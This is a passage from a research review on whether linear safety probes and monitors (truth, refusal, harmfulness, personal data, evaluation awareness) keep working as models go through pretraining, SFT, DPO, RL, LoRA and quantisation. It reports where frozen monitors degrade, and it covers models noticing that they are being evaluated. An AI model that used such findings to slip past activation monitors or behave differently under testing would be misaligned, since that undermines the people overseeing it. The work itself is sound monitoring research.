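Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at intervals during pretraining. Researchers can run all the checkpoints from one run on the same text in the same format, so a change in a probe's performance must come from the weights. Refitting the probe at every checkpoint shows when a property becomes linearly decodable. Researchers can also fit the probe at one checkpoint and run it unchanged on later ones to test whether the old direction still decodes the property.

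### When truth becomes readable

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, refitted a truth probe at checkpoints of OLMo-3, a newer series of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They used pairs of statements that differ only in the answer, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". The false answer is true of somebody else, so the words alone give a classifier little help. Wu and Wei trained logistic regressions on up to a million labelled statements and tested them on 36,000 others. The table gives the probe error (1 − AUC).

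| Checkpoint | OLMo-3 7B | OLMo-3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest tested (10,000 steps for 7B, 15,000 for 32B) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of stage 1 | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of stage 2 | 0.105 | Not tested |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |

A step is one update of the weights, and stage 1 of the 7B model's training lasted about 1.4 million steps. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with equal spread, the 7B model's errors correspond to class means 0.80 standard deviations apart at the first checkpoint and 1.73 apart in the released model. Truth was therefore weakly readable very early and became much more readable over the rest of the run.

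The improvement has at least two possible causes. A model that has not learned where Darnell served cannot mark the statement as true or false, so missing knowledge probably explains part of the early error. The model may also represent truth more consistently across the 37 kinds of fact in the dataset as pretraining continues. Testing the probe only on facts that the model already knew at the early checkpoint would help separate these causes. Prompt format may also matter, because Wu and Wei read the activation at a chat-template token, which a model early in pretraining has probably seldom seen.

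### Properties that are readable almost from the start

Other properties need much less training. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, saved every 1,000 steps from 0 to 36,000. For each layer of each checkpoint, the study trained a new linear probe to distinguish morally loaded sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman", from neutral ones, such as "She greeted the woman". By step 4,000, the average accuracy over all 16 layers was about 95%, and it hardly changed afterwards.

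The probes first became useful at different times for different properties:

| Property | Example of the contrast | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Moral vocabulary | "betrayed" or "greeted" | 1,000 |
| Sentiment | "excellent" or "terrible" food | 2,000 |
| Moral meaning in context | lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother | 5,000 |
| Grammaticality | "handed the finished report" or "handed finished the report" | 6,000 |

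Probes detected morality earlier in pretraining than grammar, but Reblitz-Richardson thinks this order depends mainly on how easily the label can be predicted from single words, so it doesn't show that the model learned about morality first. The pairs about moral meaning in context avoid strongly moral words, but a classifier based on word counts still reached 63% on them. Reblitz-Richardson therefore also trained the probe on three types of sentence and tested it on a fourth type that shared almost none of the contrasting words. According to the paper, the probe transferred. This is better evidence that the model combines words into a moral judgement than how early the probe began to work.

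A probe can detect a property of the text before the model can do anything with it. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026), in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, looked for a difference between questions that mainly need knowledge, such as anatomy, and questions that mainly need reasoning, such as abstract algebra. They used seven checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B and eleven of Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model. The first OLMo-3 checkpoint answered 28% of both kinds of question correctly, against 25% for guessing. Yet a probe on its residual stream already identified the kind of question with a macro-F1 (the accuracy measure F1, averaged over both classes) of 0.814. By the last checkpoint, the model answered 59% of the knowledge questions and 46% of the reasoning questions correctly, but the probe had only improved to 0.849. For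 Apertus, the probe went from 0.790 to 0.795.

The wording of the questions explains much of this. In a larger test on five finished models, a classifier that used only character sequences from the prompt did nearly as well as one that used activations. The activation classifier scored 0.017 to 0.070 higher, which was not statistically significant.

The geometry changed even though the probes' accuracy barely did. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad divided the squared distance between the class means by the total variance within the classes, then averaged this ratio over layers. In the residual stream, the average fell from 0.275 to 0.156 in OLMo-3 and rose from 0.252 to 0.323 in Apertus. The denominator includes variance along directions that a probe can ignore, so the ratio can fall without the classes becoming harder to separate. Each trajectory comes from a single training run, so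 the difference between the models may not generalise.

### Changes after accuracy levels off

A representation can change between two checkpoints even if the probe's accuracy is 95% at both. Reblitz-Richardson looked for such changes by adding random noise to the activations after fitting the probe. The critical noise is the smallest of five noise levels, from 0.1 to 10, at which accuracy falls below 60%. A layer with low critical noise is called fragile.

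A simple calculation shows what this measures. Suppose each class mean lies a distance *m* from the probe's threshold, and the scores in each class are normal with standard deviation *s*. If the weight vector has length 1, noise of standard deviation *σ* in every coordinate gives an accuracy of

Φ(*m*/√(*s*² + *σ*²)).

If accuracy without noise is 95%, then *m* = 1.645*s*, and accuracy falls to 60% when *σ* reaches about 6.4*s*. If it is 99%, this critical noise is about 9.1*s*. Fragility can therefore distinguish between two accuracies that are both close to the maximum. But doubling every activation would also double *s*, and therefore the critical noise, without changing the noise-free accuracy.

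Reblitz-Richardson checked the result and found that the average critical noise kept changing up to step 36,000, long after accuracy had levelled off, and that late layers tolerated 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones. But activations in late layers were also about eight times larger. Rescaling the noise to the size of each layer's activations reduced the ratio between late and early layers to about 2 and removed most of the later change over training.

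The remaining effect is modest, so the study is weak evidence that the moral representation was reorganised after step 4,000. The changes in scale could still affect a frozen probe, because they stretch its scores and can make its threshold inaccurate. Reblitz-Richardson refitted the probe at each checkpoint before adding noise, so the experiment doesn't show how much the scale changes would affect a frozen probe.

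### Freezing a predictor of the model's own success

Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, froze probes during pretraining, but they aimed to estimate benchmark scores rather than detect a concept, and to do so without making the model write out its answers. To train the probe, they sampled eight answers from the model for each question in six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and coding, and recorded the share that were correct. The probe learned to predict that share from the activations on the question alone.

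Their main probe is a small transformer. It takes in activations from every layer through learned projections and outputs one number at the last token, so it has no single direction *w* that could stay fixed or rotate. A linear alternative, which averaged the predictions of one linear regression per layer, reached an average AUC of only 0.581. The linear success probes in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* did better than that on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. Averaging over all layers, including uninformative ones, may have weakened the linear alternative.

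The table shows how well the transformer probes worked on Apertus 8B. The last row gives results for a probe fitted at the final checkpoint, the refit reference. For the AUC, Liu and colleagues counted a question as a success if at least half of the sampled answers were correct.

| Probe fitted at step | AUC there | AUC at step 2,627,000 | Squared error there | Squared error at step 2,627,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
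| 400,000 | 0.781 | 0.743 | 0.080 | 0.138 |
| 1,194,000 | 0.744 | 0.750 | 0.082 | 0.160 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.771 | 0.766 | 0.095 | 0.135 |
| 2,400,000 | 0.771 | 0.768 | 0.103 | 0.119 |
| 2,627,000 | 0.786 | 0.786 | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The earliest probe's squared error rose by 0.058 over more than two million steps, but only about half of that increase is due to the probe's age. A new probe at the final checkpoint had an error of 0.109, which is also higher than the earliest probe's error at its own checkpoint, although the two ranked questions about equally well. The error probably rose for the new probe because the model's success rates became more spread out as it improved. A weak model fails most questions, so a probe that always predicts a low success rate is rarely far wrong.

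The remaining 0.029 comes from keeping the old probe, which ranks less accurately than the new one (an AUC of 0.743 compared with 0.786). A constant error in the old probe's predictions would not affect the ranking, so it cannot be the whole explanation, even though an error of about 17 percentage points in either direction would be enough to produce the 0.029 (0.17² ≈ 0.029).

A probe's ranking of questions and the accuracy of its predicted success rates did not decline together. At the final checkpoint, the probe from step 1,194,000 ranked questions slightly better than the one from step 400,000 but had a larger squared error. The pattern is clearer in an experiment where Liu and colleagues damaged an OLMo-3 7B checkpoint by adding noise to its weights. At the heavier noise level, the model's average success rate fell from 0.498 to 0.292, but the probe's average prediction fell only from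 0.516 to 0.456, and its AUC only from 0.789 to 0.760. Someone monitoring the model with this probe would have detected the decline but greatly underestimated its size.

On undamaged OLMo-3 7B checkpoints, a probe fitted at step 200,000 had an AUC of 0.741 at step 1,400,000, compared with 0.771 for one fitted at that later step. A type of probe that added trained low-rank corrections to the model's own weights lasted less well, with an AUC at step 1,400,000 of 0.583 when fitted at step 200,000 and 0.674 when fitted anew. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the corrections suit the weights they were trained with and become obsolete as those weights change.

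They go further and describe the relation between activations and success as a property of the architecture, independent of the specific weights. Their results don't support this, because all the transfers were between checkpoints of the same run, which share a history and so probably a coordinate system. One could test the claim by applying the probe to a model of the same architecture trained from a different random initialization.

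The probe may also keep working partly because of the questions. A long competition problem is harder than a short sum for almost any checkpoint, and a small transformer that receives activations from the earliest layers can learn to estimate difficulty from the wording. Liu and colleagues did not compare the probe with a predictor given only the text. Without that comparison, an AUC of 0.74 after two million steps is good evidence that the probe is useful for monitoring a training run, but weak evidence that the model's internal representation of success is stable.

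### Continued pretraining on new data

In continued pretraining, developers train a base model further on next-token prediction, usually with a different mix of data, another language or longer documents. Examples include stages 2 and 3 of OLMo-3, which Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad describe as midtraining and long-context extension. In Wu and Wei's results, stage 2 cut the 7B model's truth error by 30%, from 0.151 to 0.105, in about 3% as many steps as stage 1. The error rose slightly after stage 3, to 0.111 in the released model, but we can't attribute such a small rise to longer documents without knowing how much the error varies between training runs.

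Even when a refitted probe improves a lot, the old probe's results can vary widely. Suppose a researcher had frozen the truth probe at the end of stage 1, when its AUC was 0.849, and run it at the end of stage 2. The table uses the cosine rule from the theory section to show how the frozen probe would perform under three possible changes in the difference between the class means, assuming normally distributed scores with unchanged spread.

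| Movement of the class difference | Frozen AUC | Refit AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Grows longer without turning | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| Grows only at right angles to the old probe, a turn of 35° | 0.849 | 0.895 |
| Turns by 60° | 0.735 | 0.895 |

The error values Wu and Wei published are not enough to tell these cases apart. Comparing the weight vectors of successive probes would not be straightforward either, because Wu and Wei chose the layer separately for each probe.

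Reblitz-Richardson tested new data on a smaller scale by fine-tuning with LoRA on three matched sets of text: stories with moral content, bare moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and general text without moral content. The best refitted probe had almost the same accuracy after each, 0.74 or 0.75. Average critical noise was 5.63 after the bare statements, and 6.94 and 7.38 after the other two. Because the test used only five noise levels, three of the 16 layers dropping from a critical noise of 10 to 3 would produce the gap between 5.63 and 6.94. Reblitz-Richardson recommends unscaled noise for comparisons within a layer, reasoning that the scale is then fixed. This is true for two datasets run through the same weights, but these three models had different weights, so differences in activation size could account for part of the gap.

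None of these four studies freezes a linear concept direction before continued pretraining and tests it afterwards. Shire and Kim come closer by moving a frozen harmfulness probe from the Llama-3 base model to the Llama-3.1 base model. When continued pretraining adds a new language or subject, a useful test would also score the old probe separately on familiar and new text. Kumar and colleagues' theory predicts that features change more on inputs like the new training data, so an average over both kinds of text could hide a failure on either.

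## Supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning compared stage by stage

The OLMo and Apertus teams released their models after each stage of SFT, preference tuning and RL, so researchers can see when a direction moves. In these series, most of the change happens during SFT. But RL can also make old probes less accurate. In a model that went straight from pretraining to RL, the accuracy of a frozen probe fell from 86% to 71%.

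### Evaluation awareness in OLMo-3

A model shows evaluation awareness if it distinguishes a test from ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied this in four versions of OLMo-3, each at 7B and 32B: the base model, the SFT model, the DPO model, and Think, the final reasoning model. For each version, they computed a separate difference-in-means direction from the same 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, they told the model in one prompt that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator.

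The SFT, DPO and Think directions were nearly identical, with cosines of at least 0.998 (angles of at most 3.6°). The base direction's cosine with these later directions was only 0.72 for the 7B model (44°) and 0.83 for the 32B model (34°). By the cosine rule, a probe along the base direction would keep 72% (7B) or 83% (32B) of the class separation available after SFT, while a probe along the SFT direction would keep at least 99.8% of the separation in the Think model. Heidari and colleagues did not test these predictions, because they recomputed the direction at each stage instead of reusing a frozen one.

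The contrast between SFT and the later stages is probably real. Using the same prompts throughout raises the cosines, but it should raise the cosine with the base model too, so it probably doesn't explain the contrast. The exact angles are less certain, because a few very large coordinates can dominate a raw cosine.

The direction was also only a moderate detector. Heidari and colleagues tested it on ordinary user conversations and questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark. Its AUC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of each finished model, but at several layers of the OLMo models it ranked the prompts worse than chance. Performance improved after SFT and then levelled off.

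Adding the direction made the models more likely to mention that they might be in a test, and this steering effect grew at every stage while concentrating in fewer layers. The direction barely turned after SFT, so most of the growth must have another cause. The later layers may respond more strongly to the same vector, or the vector may be longer, since Heidari and colleagues scaled it to each model's average activation size. A steering vector from the SFT model could therefore point the right way in the Think model but still need a different strength.

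### Bindings and judgments in OLMo-2 and Apertus

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* reports a similar jump at SFT for a different property. Each prompt lists several names with a task for each, followed by distracting words and a question about one name's task. A probe at the last token predicts which of 25 candidate tasks is correct. In OLMo-2 7B, the accuracy of a probe refitted at each stage rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after SFT, then levelled off. The model's own answers also improved at SFT.

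Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared what models represent with what they answer. One task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Laubrock used *d*′ to measure how well the model's relative preference for answering "AI" separated AI texts from human ones. A *d*′ of zero means the model did no better than guessing, and a negative value means it tended to score human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

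The table shows how the models' answers changed. The evaluation-awareness rows give the share of answers in which a judge model found at least a weak sign that the model suspected it was being tested.

| Measure | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B: wrong answers to 400 binding questions | 194 | 58 | 49 | 48 |
| OLMo-2 7B: *d*′ for who wrote textbook summaries | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.46 | −0.44 |
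| OLMo-3 7B: signs of evaluation awareness | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| OLMo-3 32B: signs of evaluation awareness | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

SFT removed 136 of the 146 binding errors that post-training eliminated. The 32B model is an exception, because its signs of evaluation awareness rose almost as much at the last stage as at SFT. The direction hardly moved at the last stage, so behaviour can change a lot while a direction barely changes.

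Apertus 1.5 8B went through RL before DPO, which is an unusual order. Its *d*′ on the textbook summaries fell from 0.43 to −0.04 after SFT, then stayed near zero (0.00 after RL, −0.03 after DPO and −0.04 after a final alignment stage). The drop does not always come after SFT. On short chat messages, *d*′ for the instruct line of OLMo-3 changed little after SFT (from −0.05 to −0.09) and fell to −0.30 only after DPO.

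None of these results shows how a frozen probe would perform. The raw data for the binding results are not public, so other researchers cannot yet check those results.

Shire and Kim describe an anonymous submission from late 2026 that applies frozen probes across the SFT, preference-tuning and RL stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. By their account, most of the gap is already present after SFT. In Shire and Kim's own tests of OLMo-2, false-positive rates also changed far more at SFT than at the later stages.

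### Which tokens the change affects

Laubrock also applied probes trained on base models to their final versions, and vice versa, for six model families. Laubrock standardised each model's activations with that model's own statistics, so the probes were not fully frozen. The results show whether a probe's direction still works, but not whether its original offset and scaling do.

Probes that averaged over the text itself lost at most 0.15 in *d*′ at any depth, on average across models. Probes at the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, lost 0.7 to 1.9 on average in the upper third of the layers. A loss of 1.0 would halve the separation of a probe with a *d*′ of 2.0.

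The small loss on the text is partly a ceiling effect. Most probes for the textbook summaries and newspaper articles separated the classes almost perfectly, so a moderate rotation might not have lowered their scores. The short chats are more informative because their probes, with *d*′ between 1.30 and 2.48, were far enough below the ceiling for a decline to show. The largest loss on the chats was only 0.16.

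To find where SFT had its effect, Laubrock copied activations between the base and SFT versions of OLMo-2 and Apertus while they processed the same prompt. From the middle layers onward, copying the activations of the text tokens did not change the authorship judgments. Copying those of the question and answer cue that follow the text transferred most or all of the difference between the two versions. A probe on the last token is thus more likely to be affected by SFT than one on the user's text, at least for authorship.

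Negated statements are a counterexample. The base version of OLMo-2 judged sentences such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" poorly (*d*′ = 0.80), but the SFT version judged them well (*d*′ = 3.36). At layer 12, copying only the SFT model's activations for the statement into the base model produced 82% of this improvement. SFT had changed how the model represented the statement, and the base model's later layers could use the new representation.

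A truth direction can also change in meaning during SFT. Laubrock trained truth probes on simple statements without negation and tested them on negated ones in the same model. In the base versions of OLMo-2 and Apertus, the probes tended to score false negated statements above true ones, with *d*′ values of −1.28 and −1.43. They apparently detected whether the city and country in a statement matched and ignored the word "not". After SFT, new probes trained in the same way scored +0.69 and +3.05. A truth probe refitted after SFT may therefore measure a somewhat different property, even with the same training prompts.

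### How much RL changes

RL often changes a model's weights and activations very little. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that RL updated only 5% to 30% of the parameters. Tsatsos's results fit this pattern, with activation cosines of at least 0.9998 after RL and 0.79 to 0.96 after SFT-based distillation.

A low-rank update can protect a probe in a way that a sparse update does not. Changing only the diagonal of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix alters 0.02% of its entries but can move the output in all 4,096 directions. The share of altered parameters therefore does not measure movement along *w*.

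The binding study also provides the best evidence that RL can damage a frozen probe. It followed a version of OLMo-3 7B that the model's developers had trained from the base model with RL on programming tasks, without any SFT. Over the course of RL, the accuracy of a binding probe fitted on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. The binding had become harder to read even with a refitted probe, and the frozen probe lost a further 0.078.

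However, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* reports inconsistent results for the refit probe. Another analysis in the paper finds no trend in refit accuracy over 2,400 RL steps, although the model's own accuracy with ten bindings in the prompt fell from 0.590 to 0.510. The two analyses apparently used different checkpoints. One lists five checkpoints, but the frozen probe's unbroken decline has an exact p-value of 0.0004, which is possible only with seven (2/7! ≈ 0.0004). With so few points from one training run, the lack of a trend is weak evidence that nothing changed.

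This loss can be consistent with Tsatsos's cosines. The binding probe chooses among 25 tasks using a separate weight vector for each. If RL shifts all activations by the same small amount, it adds a different constant to each task's score, which can change which task scores highest. The same shift would not change a two-class AUC. The drop in accuracy is therefore partly comparable to a threshold error, and the frozen probe may have kept more of its ranking ability than 0.714 suggests.

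### Three training methods from the same starting point

In a stage series, the method, the data and the order all change together. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, instead applied three methods separately to each of three models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. All three methods taught the models to refuse harmful requests:

- Ordinary SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 prompts from a safety dataset.
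- Reasoning SFT added written reasoning to the example answers, explaining whether the request was safe.
- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) used pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Unlike DPO, it needs no fixed copy of the earlier model, and it combines the preference comparison with ordinary imitation of the preferred answer.

Nguyen and colleagues used 256 pairs of prompts to compute a refusal direction for every model. Each training method produced a direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. In all three models, the directions after ordinary SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than to the direction after reasoning SFT.

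How closely the directions agreed depended on the layer and the model. In Gemma, all three directions came closer together in layers 13 to 21, but the cosine between the SFT and ORPO directions then fell from 0.80 to 0.72 in the late layers. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain this drop, because directions that Nguyen and colleagues recomputed from resampled prompts had cosines above 0.9 in this model. In Qwen, only the SFT and ORPO directions came closer together in the middle layers, and the effect was weakest in Llama.

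In Llama and Qwen, the length of the refusal direction relative to the average activation peaked between about layers 22 and 30 after SFT and ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after reasoning SFT. A layer that works well for a refusal probe after one training method may therefore work poorly after another.

### Steering after each method

Nguyen and colleagues then steered each model with its own refusal direction. They compared "recognition" layers, where the direction was longest relative to the activations, with "execution" layers, where replacing the activations had the most effect on whether the model refused. The table shows the results of steering towards refusal at the greatest strength they tried. When the two sets of layers differ, it shows the results for the recognition layers. A jailbreak succeeds if the model gives a harmful answer. General knowledge is the model's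 accuracy on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

| Model and training | Jailbreak success, before → after | General knowledge, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SFT | 43.2% → 35.2% | 52.5% → 53.0% |
| Gemma, reasoning SFT | 36.0% → 17.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.2% → 2.8% | 45.0% → 47.0% |
| Qwen, SFT | 32.8% → 5.6% | 59.0% → 30.0% |
| Qwen, reasoning SFT | 32.4% → 30.8% | 64.5% → 59.0% |
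| Qwen, ORPO | 16.4% → 7.6% | 49.5% → 34.0% |

No training method made steering reliable across models. Reasoning SFT gave the largest effect in Gemma and almost none in Qwen. In Qwen, the strongest steering after SFT also halved the model's general knowledge. Steering Qwen at its execution layers left knowledge intact but lowered jailbreak success by only 10.8 points. In Llama, steering at even half the maximum strength reduced general knowledge to between 0% and 4% after every training method.

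Small differences in the table mean little because each result comes from a single run, and the unsteered Qwen ORPO model scored 49.5% on general knowledge in one set of runs and 57.0% in another. The large effects, such as the 18.8-point fall in Gemma after reasoning SFT, are less likely to be noise.

### Why SFT might move directions most

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training objective, and not only the data, shapes the refusal direction, but their experiment doesn't establish this. The refusal directions from ordinary and reasoning SFT differed more than those from SFT and ORPO, which use different objectives. Both kinds of SFT use next-token prediction and differ in the text of the answers. This suggests that the content of the answers matters at least as much as the objective. ORPO may also have stayed close to SFT because its objective includes an imitation component.

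ORPO also used different data, with 11,179 prompts drawn from the safety dataset, while four fifths of the SFT prompts were harmless. At the reported batch size, three passes through the data take about 260 weight updates for ORPO and 470 for SFT. Any of these differences could have affected the direction.

Laubrock provides cleaner evidence that the content of the training data affects how well probes transfer. The experiment fine-tuned the OLMo-2 base model with SFT on 20,000 ordinary conversations, then repeated the training with about 2,000 authorship judgments added. The objective, the learning rate and the conversations stayed the same. For newspaper texts, probes read at the last token and transferred between the base and fine-tuned models lost 0.22 in *d*′ when the data contained only conversations. The loss was 2.09 with correctly labelled judgments added and 0.86 with randomly labelled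 ones. At the text tokens, there was almost no loss under any condition. How far SFT moves a direction can therefore depend heavily on whether the data train the model to use the property that the direction represents.

The order of training is another plausible explanation. SFT has to turn a text predictor into an assistant, whereas DPO and RL start from a model that already answers questions. ORPO moved the refusal direction when it started from base models, while DPO hardly moved the evaluation direction when it started from an SFT model. RL on programming tasks also damaged the binding probe when it came first. These comparisons fit the explanation, but they also differ in method, property and model. Coming first is also not enough to cause a large change. In Laubrock's run, LoRA training on 20,000 conversations, about 2% of the official SFT data, left authorship judgments close to the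 base model's.

Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that RL updates are sparse mainly because the model trains on its own answers. But such on-policy data cannot be necessary for a stable direction, because DPO normally uses a stored set of answer pairs, and the evaluation direction stayed just as stable through DPO as through the final stage.

Learning rates are harder to rule out because developers often use lower ones for DPO and RL than for SFT. A low rate can make an update look sparse because released weights are often stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which a weight of 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012. Rounding removes any total change below 0.00006. With Adam, a common optimiser that moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, a visible change would take about 60 steps in the same direction at a rate of 0.000001 and about six at 0.00001. Nguyen and colleagues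 used the same rate of 0.00001 for SFT and ORPO, and both moved the refusal direction. In Jain and colleagues' letter-counting models, refit probes lost accuracy only at the higher of two rates, which also suggests that the learning rate matters.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by taking a base model and its SFT successor and training different copies of each with the same SFT or the same RL, matching learning rates and numbers of updates. If a second round of SFT moved a frozen probe's scores as little as RL did, the order of the stages would explain more than the training method. The released series of checkpoints cannot distinguish between the explanations because each stage has its own data, learning rate and length, and always follows the same earlier stages.

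The largest gap in the evidence concerns long RL runs. The programming branch of OLMo-3 covers 2,400 steps on a 7B model, and the frozen binding probe was least accurate at the last checkpoint. The much longer RL runs used to train the reasoning and agent models of 2026 could move directions further, but hardly any published tests evaluate a frozen probe before and after such a run.

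## Controlled experiments with low-rank and quantised updates

Researchers who fine-tune or quantise a model themselves can change one thing at a time and run the same prompts through both versions in the same format. Released versions of a model may differ in data, training stages and prompt format all at once. Three teams have run controlled experiments on frozen safety probes, using LoRA, QLoRA and quantisation. Quantisation barely affected the probes in all but one small model. Fine-tuning often damaged them, but the damage varied widely with the training data and what the probe measured.

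### Twelve updates to two instruct models

Duan ran the largest of these experiments, on the instruct versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes covered four properties, which Duan calls monitors:

| Monitor | What the probe had to tell apart |
|---|---|
| Harmfulness | Harmful and benign prompts from WildGuardMix |
| High stakes | Synthetic high-stakes and low-stakes prompts on the same topics |
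| Personal data | Texts with and without personal information |
| Refusal | XSTest's unsafe prompts and its safe prompts with alarming wording |

Each monitor had up to 1,000 examples, 70% of them for training. Duan fitted probes at six layers, from layer 4 to layer 24, and repeated each fit five times on different 85% samples of the training examples.

Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantisation. Two rounded the weights to 8 or 4 bits with a standard software library, two (GPTQ and AWQ) rounded the weights with more elaborate methods, and one rounded the activations as well. Three updates were rank-16 LoRA adapters, one trained on general instructions, one on safety and refusals, and one on rewriting text to remove personal data. Another three were the same adapters merged into the model's weights. The last was a QLoRA adapter trained for safety on a 4-bit model.

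The results are counted in cells, each a combination of one model, update, monitor, layer and probe fit. Qwen went through all twelve updates and Gemma through nine, because three of the quantised versions were not publicly available for Gemma. These 21 model-update pairs give 21 × 4 × 6 × 5 = 2,520 cells. Duan set two criteria for a stale probe before the full run and counts them separately. A big drop is a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more, and an operational failure is a final AUC below 0.70. All cells met the minimum starting AUC of 0.75.

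### Quantisation and fine-tuning

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Weights and activations quantised | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

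The contrast does not depend on the cut-off Duan chose for a big drop. With any cut-off from 0.03 to 0.07, quantisation caused big drops in fewer than 7% of cells, while each kind of fine-tuning caused them in more than 35%. Fine-tuning lowered AUC at most of the six layers, but quantisation had little effect at any of them.

Duan's explanation is that quantisation is designed to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning is meant to change it. Geometry may also be part of the reason, since rounding errors have no particular reason to align with a probe, and an error spread over thousands of directions barely changes the score along one of them.

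Duan gives a 95% interval of 40% to 47% for the rate of big drops under LoRA, which treats the 720 cells as independent. But the cells come from only six adapters, three per model, and the five probes in each set share most of their training examples, so the exact percentages are less certain than they would be with 720 independent cells. When Duan trained the safety adapter with three random seeds, the median change in AUC differed by up to 0.024 between seeds, which is large compared with the typical loss of 0.037.

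A smaller experiment partly confirms the contrast. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested ordinary linear probes on XSTest as a baseline for a different kind of probe they propose. They used the instruct versions of Qwen2.5-3B and 7B and averaged the results over the same six layers as Duan. Quantising the 7B model lowered AUC by at most 0.003. Quantising the 3B model lowered it by 0.023 at 8 bits and 0.036 at 4 bits, mostly because of one layer. If nearly all of the 4-bit loss came from that layer, its probe lost about 0.2, which would have been a serious problem for a developer using that probe.

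Fine-tuning the two models to refuse harmful requests lowered the average AUC by 0.048 to 0.098:

| Model | Training examples | Change in AUC after LoRA | Change in AUC after QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 256 | −0.097 | −0.093 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 512 | −0.080 | −0.098 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 256 | −0.081 | −0.048 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 512 | −0.051 | −0.058 |

These results cast doubt on Duan's conclusion that adapting a quantised model is riskier than ordinary LoRA. Averaged over the four settings, the loss was 0.074 for QLoRA and 0.077 for LoRA. QLoRA looks worse in Duan's table, but its row covers only safety training, while the LoRA row averages over safety, general and personal-data training. Duan also calls QLoRA the most damaging single condition, which would make it worse than LoRA on the same safety data, but the paper gives no separate rate for LoRA with safety training.

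### Merged and runtime adapters as a control

A developer can serve a LoRA model in two ways. A runtime adapter keeps the matrices *A* and *B* separate from the original weights *W*, and the layer computes *Wh* + *B*(*Ah*) for each input *h*. Alternatively, the developer can merge the adapter by computing *W* + *BA* once, storing the result, and discarding *A* and *B*. The two layers would have identical outputs in exact arithmetic, so they differ in practice only in rounding and in the software that runs them.

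If either of those had caused the probe failures, the runtime and merged models would have failed at different rates. Duan found a median difference in AUC of 0.0000 between matched cells, and only three cells had a big drop under one version but not the other. The failures therefore come from the weight changes made in training, not from how the model was served. A developer can test an old probe on either version and expect the result to hold for the other.

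Because the results agree, the merged cells are close to repeats of the runtime cells and add almost no evidence about how often a new adapter would damage a probe.

### Differences between monitors

Personal-data probes had big drops in 57% of cells and refusal probes in 8%. These rates include the quantised models, which make up a third of the cells for each monitor. Since quantisation caused only 16 big drops in the whole benchmark, the rates for fine-tuning alone must lie in the narrow ranges shown in the table below. The last column converts the median AUCs to class separation with the formula AUC = Φ(*d*′/√2) from the theory section. This conversion is rough because it assumes normally distributed scores and combines medians from different cells.

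| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change | Big drops, all updates | Big drops, fine-tuning only | Separation lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 82–86% | 31% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 50–54% | 12% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 31% | 12% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 8–12% | 8% |

Monitors that started with a higher AUC had big drops less often, partly because of how a big drop is defined. A probe with an AUC of 0.993 has to lose about 35% of its class separation before its AUC falls by 0.05, while one with an AUC of 0.848 has to lose only 19%. Measured by separation, the personal data monitor is still clearly the most fragile of the four, but the other three are close together. The sevenfold spread in the rate of big drops therefore exaggerates how differently fine-tuning affected the four monitors.

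The low starting point matters even more for operational failures. Personal-data probes account for 179 of the 231 failures, and half of those probes started less than 0.15 above the 0.70 limit.

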